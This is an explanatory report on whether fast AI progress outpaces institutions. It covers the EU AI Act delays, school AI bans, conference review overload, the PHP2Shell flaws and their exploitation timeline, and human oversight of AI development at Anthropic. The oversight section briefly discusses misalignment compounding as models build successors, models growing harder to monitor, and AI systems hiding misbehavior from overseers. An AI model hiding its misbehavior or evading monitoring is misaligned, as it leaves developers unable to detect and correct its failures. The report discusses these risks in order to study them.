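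|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years after the technology appears | 5 years | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 years after the technology appears | 30 years | 167 | 417 |
| 2 years after half the systems are in use | 5 years | 900 | 2,025 |
| 2 years after half the systems are in use | 30 years | 567 | 4,817 |

The fast spread does six times as much harm as the slow one if lawmakers start work as soon as the technology appears. But if they wait until the problem is common, the slow spread does more than twice as much harm as the fast one, because the rule takes 17 years to arrive. The legal lag behind Ogburn's industrial accidents was partly of this kind, since most voters never saw the machines. In both cases, the fast spread leaves more systems to change once the rule arrives. This is the part of Collingridge's dilemma in which a technology is hard to change because it is already widely used.

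The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, says that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. Evidence about risks also emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

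Their example is the use of computing power to decide which models need strict oversight. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. A model can therefore become more capable without any increase in the training calculations that the rule counts.

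The threshold would have had this weakness even if the new technique had arrived slowly, because the problem is what the rule measures. A slower arrival would only have given lawmakers more time to fix it. Several other obstacles that Bengio and colleagues list have little to do with speed. For example, developers keep much of their training data secret, and it is often unclear who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

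### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's strictest duties for companies, which apply to "high-risk" systems. The deadline for stand-alone systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess credit, moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. According to the National Law Review, the postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

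In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed the postponement on delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities to enforce the AI Act, not on the pace of AI. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the new dates give the standards committee time to finish. These delays could have happened with a much slower technology. But the speed of adoption affects how much harm the postponement does, because more employers may start using AI to screen applicants during the extra 16 months.

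The same regulation also contains a case where AI did change faster than the law, even though lawmakers acted quickly by European standards. They added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, citing the widespread use of such systems since the act was adopted. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026, a little over two years after the act entered into force.

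### Schools have little evidence to go on

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT from its schools in December 2022 and New York blocked it in January 2023, both within weeks of the chatbot's release. Both districts began to relent in 2023. In March 2026 New York proposed letting individual teachers decide on most student uses of AI, but put the plan on hold after an intense backlash. Then, on September 2, it banned AI tools for students through eighth grade for the school year and limited high school students to a set of approved tools. Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium for its roughly 378,000 students on the same day. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that the Los Angeles moratorium surprised even district officials. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that New York's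 ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of its enrollment.

The districts had little research to guide these decisions. Researchers have not yet established how to teach well with AI and may not for years, according to Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein (2026) in *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI*.

Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein attribute the shortage of evidence partly to speed. They write about university science teaching, where reformers have usually tested a new method before spreading it. But generative AI is what the education researchers Reich and Dukes call an "arrival technology", one that students start using before anyone has tested what it does to learning. Calculators arrived in a similar way, but a new kind (handheld, scientific, graphing and then web-based) came only about once every ten years, so schools had time to adapt, whereas an AI tool can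 be obsolete within a semester.

Suppose a study takes two years to plan, run and publish. If the tools change every ten years, schools can use the results for up to eight years, but if they change every six months, the study describes a tool four versions old when it comes out. Schools would have useful evidence along the way if the same tools arrived more slowly, so speed itself causes this harm. The harm is smaller when findings carry over from one version to the next. For instance, the difference between explaining a problem to a student and solving it for them may matter whichever model they use.

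A pause doesn't produce evidence by itself. Both districts now have a year to write longer-term policies, but the Los Angeles moratorium covers only the district's own devices, so students can still use AI on their phones at home. A year without AI in the classroom will teach the district little about how to use it there. New York plans pilots in some schools, which could provide evidence if the city compares those schools with similar ones that don't use AI. The coalition that campaigned for the ban objects to the pilots and complains that the city has no metrics for evaluating the tools.

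### More cases than people can judge

Scientific conferences offer unusually clear figures on overload. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. The public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, also rose quickly, from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000 in successive years.

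STOC's committee has 99 members and three months to decide which papers to accept. If every paper gets three reviews, 1,665 papers require about 50 reviews per member, or four a week, compared with two a week for 800 papers. Outside reviewers do some of this work. When a training queue grows, displaced workers wait longer, but a conference has a fixed date, so more submissions force reviewers to give each paper less attention, which is likely to lead to worse decisions.

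The committee therefore adopted several experimental rules:

- No author can appear on more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- Each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers can both use AI, but they have to disclose it.

The new rules also have drawbacks. STOC has dropped anonymous submission for 2027, which makes it easier for reviewers to favor famous names. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers can also reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits, which could hurt authors who do good work but present it badly. The committee may have fewer than the 1,665 listed papers to judge, because the list predates the video deadline and any paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

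Some of STOC's trouble comes from speed. If submissions had taken ten years to double, they would have grown by about 7 percent a year, and the committee could have recruited and trained more reviewers. But the committee also worried about authors who use AI to solve an open problem and can't explain the result or why it matters. Such papers would make bad talks however slowly they arrived. The public list doesn't show how many papers relied on AI, although the disclosure rule should let someone count them later.

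Public offices can also become overwhelmed when cases arrive too fast. The clearest example comes from the pandemic rather than from AI. New claims for unemployment benefits in the United States rose from fewer than 300,000 a week in mid-March 2020 to more than 6 million two weeks later, according to the Labor Department. In those two weeks, state offices received about as many claims as they had handled without much trouble in ten ordinary months, and many people waited weeks or months for their money. This points to speed as the main cause of the delays, though the pandemic had also disrupted the offices themselves, which may explain part of them.

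### A century of decisions in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen within a decade. Both problems then occur at once. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, which leaves hardly any time to write rules for the bomb before it exists. Major decisions also come closer together. Thirty newly independent countries write constitutions within a year, and governments set up the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months.

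The thought experiment is close to a fixed-endpoint comparison, because the discoveries are the same and only the time available changes. Institutions usually improve by trial and error, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that trial and error over a human lifetime would be too slow in such a decade. A government that got its first nuclear policy wrong would have months rather than years to notice and try another.

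AI may speed up some fields much more than others. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, while drug development would still have to wait for slow experiments. If so, the bodies that oversee software would come under pressure well before those that approve medicines.

People might still be better off overall in the fast decade, even if their governments made more mistakes, because it would bring a century of better medicine and rising wealth much sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't say the fast decade would be worse overall, but they want preparations to begin before the acceleration starts.

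### How much can institutions speed up?

One reply is that institutions are slow mainly when nothing forces them to hurry, so their usual pace doesn't show how fast they can act in a crisis. In March 2020 the United States enacted a huge relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. That December it authorized a COVID vaccine, less than a year after scientists had identified the virus.

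But states then had to carry out the relief law. It added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't quickly calculate a different amount for each person. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programs had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. Even the vaccine was delayed, because the key meeting on authorizing it took place almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have been one cause.

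To move quickly in an emergency, institutions also have to set other work aside. A legislature can do that for one crisis, but not for ten in the same year. This makes the pandemic a weak precedent for a period when AI forces many decisions at once. That limit is one reason some people want to slow AI down until institutions can catch up.

Institutions can also use AI themselves, and conferences have already started. Google researchers built a tool that checks papers for errors, and authors tried it before submitting to STOC 2026 (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*). In January 2026, the machine learning conference ICML offered the tool to its own authors. In less than two weeks, it gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, each within about 30 minutes. AISTATS, another conference, includes an AI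 review in the schedule in its *Call for Papers*, and authors receive it alongside the human reviews.

AI is likely to help more with backlogs than with outdated rules. It can check a proof or calculate a benefit in minutes, and a benefits office with better software might have coped far better in 2020. But the AI Act was delayed because committees had to agree on standards and 27 countries had to set up authorities. AI can draft a standard quickly, but companies and governments still have to accept it. AI also cannot shorten a study that has to measure a full school year of learning.

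AI can add to a backlog as well as help clear it. The tool that helps a reviewer find a mistake also helps an author finish another paper, so the number of papers waiting for review can keep growing even as each one takes less time to check. Software maintainers have the same problem, because AI can find flaws faster than they can patch them.

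## Does fast progress in AI favor attackers over defenders?

Fast progress in AI favors attackers as long as it speeds up the search for software flaws more than repairs. That seems to be happening now, although the advantage may not last. The main test so far involved two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, and attackers did much less damage than many security experts had feared.

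### A contest of rates

A software flaw is dangerous from the moment attackers can use it until the owners of most affected computers have installed a repair, called a patch. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. But installing a patch still depends on people, who have to check that it won't break anything else and often have to wait until they can switch the system off.

Suppose attackers need 50 days to work out how to use a newly announced flaw, and a company needs 60 days to install the patch. The company is then exposed for 10 days. If AI makes the attackers ten times faster and the company twice as fast, the attackers need 5 days and the company needs 30, so the exposure grows to 25 days.

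The same change would help a company that was already far behind. If attackers had originally needed only 20 days, the company's exposure would have fallen from 40 days to 28. With these speedups, exposure grows only if attackers used to need more than five ninths as much time as the company. It grows most for organizations that used to be almost as fast as the attackers.

The number of flaws matters too, because the people who write patches can be a bottleneck, like the training queue. Imagine a program with 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and assume attackers learn of each one as soon as anyone does. The last column of the table gives the total time that known flaws stay unfixed.

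| | Flaws found per year | Flaws fixed per year | Largest backlog | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 flaw-years |
| Search ten times faster | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 4,500 flaw-years |
| Search ten times faster, repair twice as fast | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 2,000 flaw-years |
| Both ten times faster | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 flaw-years |

The program has the same flaws in every row, so the exposure depends on how quickly flaws are found relative to how quickly they are fixed. But the table leaves out a danger of the slow path, which is that attackers have more time to find each flaw on their own. Before AI, the average flaw stays in the program for five years before anyone finds and fixes it, compared with two and a half years in the third row. The fast path is worse only if attackers would not have found the flaws on their own during those extra years.

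### Two old flaws in PHP

About 70 percent of websites use PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on someone else's server. The flaws had been in the software for more than a decade, according to the article.

An outside audit had found one of the bugs in 2024. Greig (2026) explains in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* why the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, didn't fix it then. Its engineers worried that any fix might break existing websites or require changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work to do. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

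On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported both flaws after an AI-assisted review showed how serious they were. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. If several teams can find a flaw in the same year, attackers with similar tools can probably find it too. In response, the foundation made the repair its top priority and released it 71 days later.

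The maintainers had already had about two years to deal with the flaw they knew about. Slower progress in AI would have given them more time, but they needed more people and a reason to hurry. Whittaker notes that PHP receives more and more reports of flaws while its number of contributors stays about the same.

The foundation had sent the patches to large web hosting companies in advance, under an agreement to keep them secret. Two days before the public release, rumors appeared on social media. Calif then mistakenly published a video that revealed more details, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to October 21. Early that morning Chainguard, a software distributor, broke the agreement by publishing the fix, which attackers could study while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive said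 reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) disputed those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*.

### How fast were the attacks and the repairs?

Attackers started trying to use the flaws before the public had a patch:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Calif reports the flaws to the PHP Foundation | August 11 | 71 before |
| Amazon records the first attempted attack | October 17 | 4 before |
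| Public patch | October 21 | 0 |
| Most of the break-ins in the largest reported campaign | October 23–24 | 2 to 3 after |
| Deadline for US federal agencies to install the patch | October 29 | 8 after |

The attempts before October 21 suggest that some skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently.

Repairs on individual servers will take much longer. VirusTotal, a service that tracks malicious software, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000, about 15 percent, used versions so old that the PHP project no longer repairs them. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, which would leave them exposed until someone replaces them.

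Even attentive owners lost time. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. Alspach's *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) points out that the delay may also depend on the organization's size. Early access to the patch favored customers of the biggest hosting companies, who may not have had to do anything themselves.

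### Why were there no mass break-ins?

The expected wave of break-ins had not come by October 26, five days after the patch. Researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread success. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew an earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

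Security firms reported some real attacks later that week. GreyNoise counted at least six that succeeded. Dream described a campaign that had compromised 24 firewalls, two of them apparently in an environment affiliated with the US government, and attributed it to a Chinese group. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, says that the attackers had narrowed about 19,000 possible targets to 240. The attacks were serious for the victims but fell far short of a takeover of much of the web.

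One explanation is that secrecy gave the large hosting companies time to patch their servers before most attackers knew what to look for. The other is that the flaws were hard to exploit. Experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that most of the attack programs in circulation worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Nobody has measured how much each factor helped.

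Maintainers can organize another secret release for the next flaw, although this one leaked in its last days. The difficulty of exploiting a flaw is less dependable protection if AI keeps improving. Trail of Bits already has an unreleased attack program that its chief executive says works against standard PHP setups, so skilled people had overcome that difficulty within weeks.

### The cost of defending in a hurry

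Defending quickly does some harm even if no attack succeeds. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the PHP release. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks also went offline, and that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they knew of no successful attack. By December some people in the industry were asking whether it had overreacted, a question Irei (2026) discusses in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The question is hard to answer because the precautions may be one reason so little happened.

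Hurried patches can also break the systems they are meant to protect. In November 2026 a string of outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). The US government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and nobody has found a common cause. But Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organizations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, which can itself cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such urgent patching.

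The NSA's outage is a plausible example of harm from speed, because with more time its staff could have tested the changes more thoroughly before installing them. The other outages are not good evidence of such harm. Large computer systems failed during routine updates long before AI began finding flaws, and several failures within a week or so can happen by chance.

### How much warning do defenders get?

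Defenders would be better off if they could use a new AI capability before attackers did. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time they have to do this an "adaptation buffer", which runs from when a capability first appears at a leading developer until it is widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments can't permanently keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it, because the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A capability that first requires one of the world's largest computing clusters can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

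Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for a time, or by delaying the release of versions that anyone can download. Better forecasts also help, because defenders who know that a capability is coming can prepare before it arrives by training the operators of power grids and hospitals, putting better tools into ordinary security software and planning how to recover from a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case earlier for reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread, partly because controlling its spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

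The table's third row shows the effect of giving defenders a head start. If attackers find the flaws in the same order and at the same pace as defenders but start six months later, total exposure falls from 2,000 flaw-years to about 1,530. A one-year head start reduces it to 1,125, and a four-year head start eliminates it. The first few months help the most, but a short head start doesn't clear the backlog.

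In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were some months behind the best closed ones. A few months would have been enough to write the PHP patch, which took 71 days once the foundation treated it as urgent, but not to replace hundreds of thousands of servers running obsolete software. Defenders may also have less time than the lag suggests. Attackers may get access to a closed model, and a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, as Toner warns.

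Faster progress can leave the buffer unchanged but give defenders more capabilities to prepare for at once. If open-weight models stay six months behind while all models improve twice as fast, defenders still have six months to prepare for each new capability. If a dangerous capability appears every two years, each buffer ends long before the next one begins, but if one appears every two months, three buffers overlap at any time and the same security staff have to deal with all of them. Toner writes "I don't particularly like our chances" about this kind of congestion, in which several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

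### Letting defenders go first

Staged access is one way to use the buffer. A developer gives a new model to software maintainers and security companies, lets them find and repair flaws, and only then releases it to everyone. This favors defenders without permanently denying the model to the public.

The PHP patch followed the same principle, except that defenders got early access to a repair rather than a model. It ran into problems that staged access to AI would probably share. A small group leaves out most of the people who need protection, but expanding it raises the risk that a video posted by mistake or an impatient distributor will end the head start for everyone. Early access also does little for a project that already knows about a flaw but has nobody free to fix it. Paying maintainers might help such a project more than a better model would.

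A developer can also delay the model itself, as OpenAI decided to do with Astra in August 2026 because of cybersecurity risks. A delay by one company gives defenders more time only if attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere, which is one reason some people want the whole industry to slow down. How much the extra time helps depends on what defenders do with it. They can repair software during the delay if they have early access to the model, but if nobody has access or prepares, the same flaws will still be there when the model is released.

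### Will defenders win in the end?

Many old software flaws have survived because nobody had the time to look for them. If AI makes the search easy, maintainers can work through old programs once and check new ones before releasing them. Attackers would then have to search software that defenders had already examined with the same tools or better ones. On this view, the danger comes from the transition, while the backlog of old flaws is being found and cleared quickly.

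The PHP case gives this view some support. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with that claim, since Calif reported the flaws more than two months before the first recorded attempt to use them. But OpenAI has an interest in presenting its models as helpful to defenders, and attackers might have used the flaws for years without leaving a record.

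Finding flaws before attackers do is of limited use on computers that never get the patch. If Cisco's estimate is right, about half of the vulnerable PHP systems could stay unpatched for years, and attackers can use each improvement in AI against them. Defenders with the best models can counter some attacks by weaker models, but Toner thinks this will work only in part. Even the strongest model doesn't help a small business that has forgotten it runs a PHP server. Some flaws also sit so deep in a program that any repair breaks something else, which delayed the PHP fix in 2024.

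New software could keep maintainers from clearing the backlog. In the table's third row, they can fix 200 flaws a year and finish after five years. If new software added 250 flaws a year, the maintainers would never finish. Checking programs before release would prevent this if the checks caught most of the flaws that attackers could later find with a better model.

Researchers could test the optimistic view by auditing the same software with each new generation of models. If each audit finds fewer serious flaws than the last, the supply is running out and the attackers' advantage should fade. If each new model finds serious flaws that the previous one missed, defenders will have to repeat the audits for as long as AI keeps improving, and how often will depend on how fast it improves.

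## Does faster AI development weaken human oversight of it?

Faster AI development weakens human oversight if the next model arrives before people have understood and corrected the last one. Anthropic seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, and human review of its code has become a bottleneck. But nobody has published figures showing that safety work is falling behind, and AI is speeding up some of that work too.

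### How unsolved problems pile up

A developer's staff have to test how a new model behaves, work out why it sometimes misbehaves, change its training, and check that the change removed the problem rather than hid it. Much of this can't begin until the model exists. Each generation can also fail in new ways. If generations come faster than the staff can fix these failures, unsolved ones accumulate, even when each model is only slightly more capable than the last.

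Suppose a developer builds six generations of models, each with ten new failures, and its staff normally fix ten failures a year.

| Pace of new models | Most failures open at once | Total time that failures stay open |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 10 | 30 failure-years |
| Two a year, failures carry over to later models | 35 | 105 failure-years |
| Two a year, failures disappear with the old model | 10 | 24 failure-years |
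| Two a year, failures carry over, repairs twice as fast | 10 | 15 failure-years |

The first two rows involve the same models and the same 60 failures, so the extra 75 failure-years come from speed. The third row counts against the argument. If a failure disappears when the developer replaces the model, faster development does slightly less total harm because each flawed model is used for a shorter time.

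Failures seem more likely to pass from one model to the next when older models help build newer ones. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how far it has automated its own research, describes a possible future in which today's rare cases of misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) compound as models build their successors. The failures would become more common and less well understood. Anthropic has not observed this compounding.

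### Too fast, or too capable?

A very capable system might be hard to oversee even if it arrived slowly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI research that relies on new mathematics, which human reviewers might struggle to follow. An extra year would help only if the reviewers were able to learn the mathematics.

Researchers could test whether auditors lack time or lack good enough methods. They could plant flaws in a single model, hand it to auditors, and count how many flaws the auditors have found after a week, a month and a year. If the count keeps rising, the auditors were short of time. If it levels off with many flaws still hidden, slower development would help only by leaving time to invent better methods.

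In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. The models' capability is a simpler explanation than the speed of their development, since the same models might have been just as hard to monitor if they had come out ten years apart. Speed has more effect on how researchers can respond, because it leaves them less time to find another way to monitor one generation of models before the next appears.

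Speed has a clearer role in testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them partly by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were getting harder to measure. Models would eventually outgrow any fixed set of tasks, but faster progress gives testers less time to write and check longer ones.

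### Speed as a warning sign

Anthropic already uses the speed of progress as a measure of risk. Its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting this threshold requires two things. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible reason for the speedup.

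In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the top threshold for self-improvement is fully automated AI research. One sign of that would be producing a new generation of models in "1/5th the wall-clock time" that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

Both companies use speed in these thresholds largely as a gauge of capability, so the thresholds don't show that either regards speed itself as the danger. OpenAI treats a fivefold speedup as evidence of what its models can do. If Anthropic doubled its pace by buying more chips, the speedup wouldn't count, even though its safety staff would have just as little time as after a doubling that did count.

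Waiting until AI can fully automate research could also mean waiting too long. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was very low.

### How fast is Anthropic moving?

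The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to other work.

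Part of the estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models gained points on the company's version of the index before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
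| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later speedup look larger than it is.

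METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, but thinks other factors mattered more when the speedup began. Progress can also accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

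Readers can't check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of how quickly its training methods are improving, along with details of bottlenecks and forecasts. If that explanation is true, publishing the evidence could itself speed up AI development. But without the evidence, outsiders have to rely on the judgment of a small team that, according to Brinsa, didn't fully agree and never asked to try the unreleased models.

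Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a sustained acceleration is clear only when the unreleased internal models are included, because the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Anyone who watches only public releases may therefore notice an acceleration months after it has begun.

Even a reviewer with access to internal data reaches its conclusions late. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version, the company thought it plausible that the pace had already more than doubled, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe,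 but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published that review on November 5, almost four months after the date it covered. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. This is a harm of speed, since the review would take just as long while twice as much change went unreviewed.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a company document dated the day before the filing said Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because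 one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Acting on expected progress is sensible if safeguards take longer to build than the next model does.

### Will the acceleration feed itself?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of the pace of AI progress implies a far larger speedup for researchers. AI capabilities grow through better training methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods require both researchers and experiments, and if the two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to produce that gain. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

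Anthropic staff similarly said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, though METR considers the polls very loose evidence. If Cotra is roughly right, a researcher does ten days of work for every day that passes for a regulator. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR's Tom Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026, gives a reason to doubt that extrapolation. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more human researchers or computing power. In their basic model, that happens if

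a + b × c > 1

Each letter is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent increase in something else:

- a is how much better training methods directly raise the rate of further improvements.
- b is how much more capable AI raises that rate.
- c is how much better methods raise AI's capabilities.

For example, if a is 0.5, b is 0.6 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.8 and the acceleration fades. If AI becomes twice as useful for research, b rises to 1.2, the total rises to 1.1, and progress keeps speeding up. Progress could still slow later if a shortage of chips, data or human judgment weakened the loop.

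Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration of AI research would sustain itself if one extra point on a capabilities index made the research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and it has been rising. This suggests AI was speeding up research but had not reached that threshold. The paper came out before METR's assessment, and both rest on uncertain data about how much AI helps researchers.

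### Why people may not speed up

AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities, and note that politics and regulation could slow deployment even if capabilities improved broadly. This would be a relief for workers but is more worrying for oversight, because the models officials have to judge would change faster while their tools might not.

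Chan and colleagues argue that institutions are already slow to respond to new technology and may not speed up just because AI research does. Time pressure could push governments into hasty rules, but it could also get their attention, and better AI forecasting could help them prepare.

People can also become the slow part of the process inside a company. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although it says this overstates the gain in productivity. Human review then became a bottleneck. If a code change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, and AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total time falls from five hours to 1.4, most of which is review.

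A bottleneck like this protects oversight as long as the company waits for the reviewers, because development then goes only as fast as people can check it. But a company under pressure from competitors may review less carefully or stop reviewing some changes. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A company can have enough reviewers and still have a gap if it decides that using them takes too much time or money.

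### Can AI speed up the checking too?

AI can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so this is an improvement, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. AI agents also produce detailed logs, and a company can monitor the agents around the clock, which employees would not accept.

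AI can also do safety research. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which resembles the problem people will face with very capable AI. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

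If agents like these learn to repair failures in full-sized models, repairs could keep up with faster development, as in the last row of the table of failures. Speed would then reduce the total harm.

But an agent that can test thousands of fixes against a score is much less useful until someone has noticed the failure and found a way to measure it. Chan and colleagues think safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities for this reason, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior.

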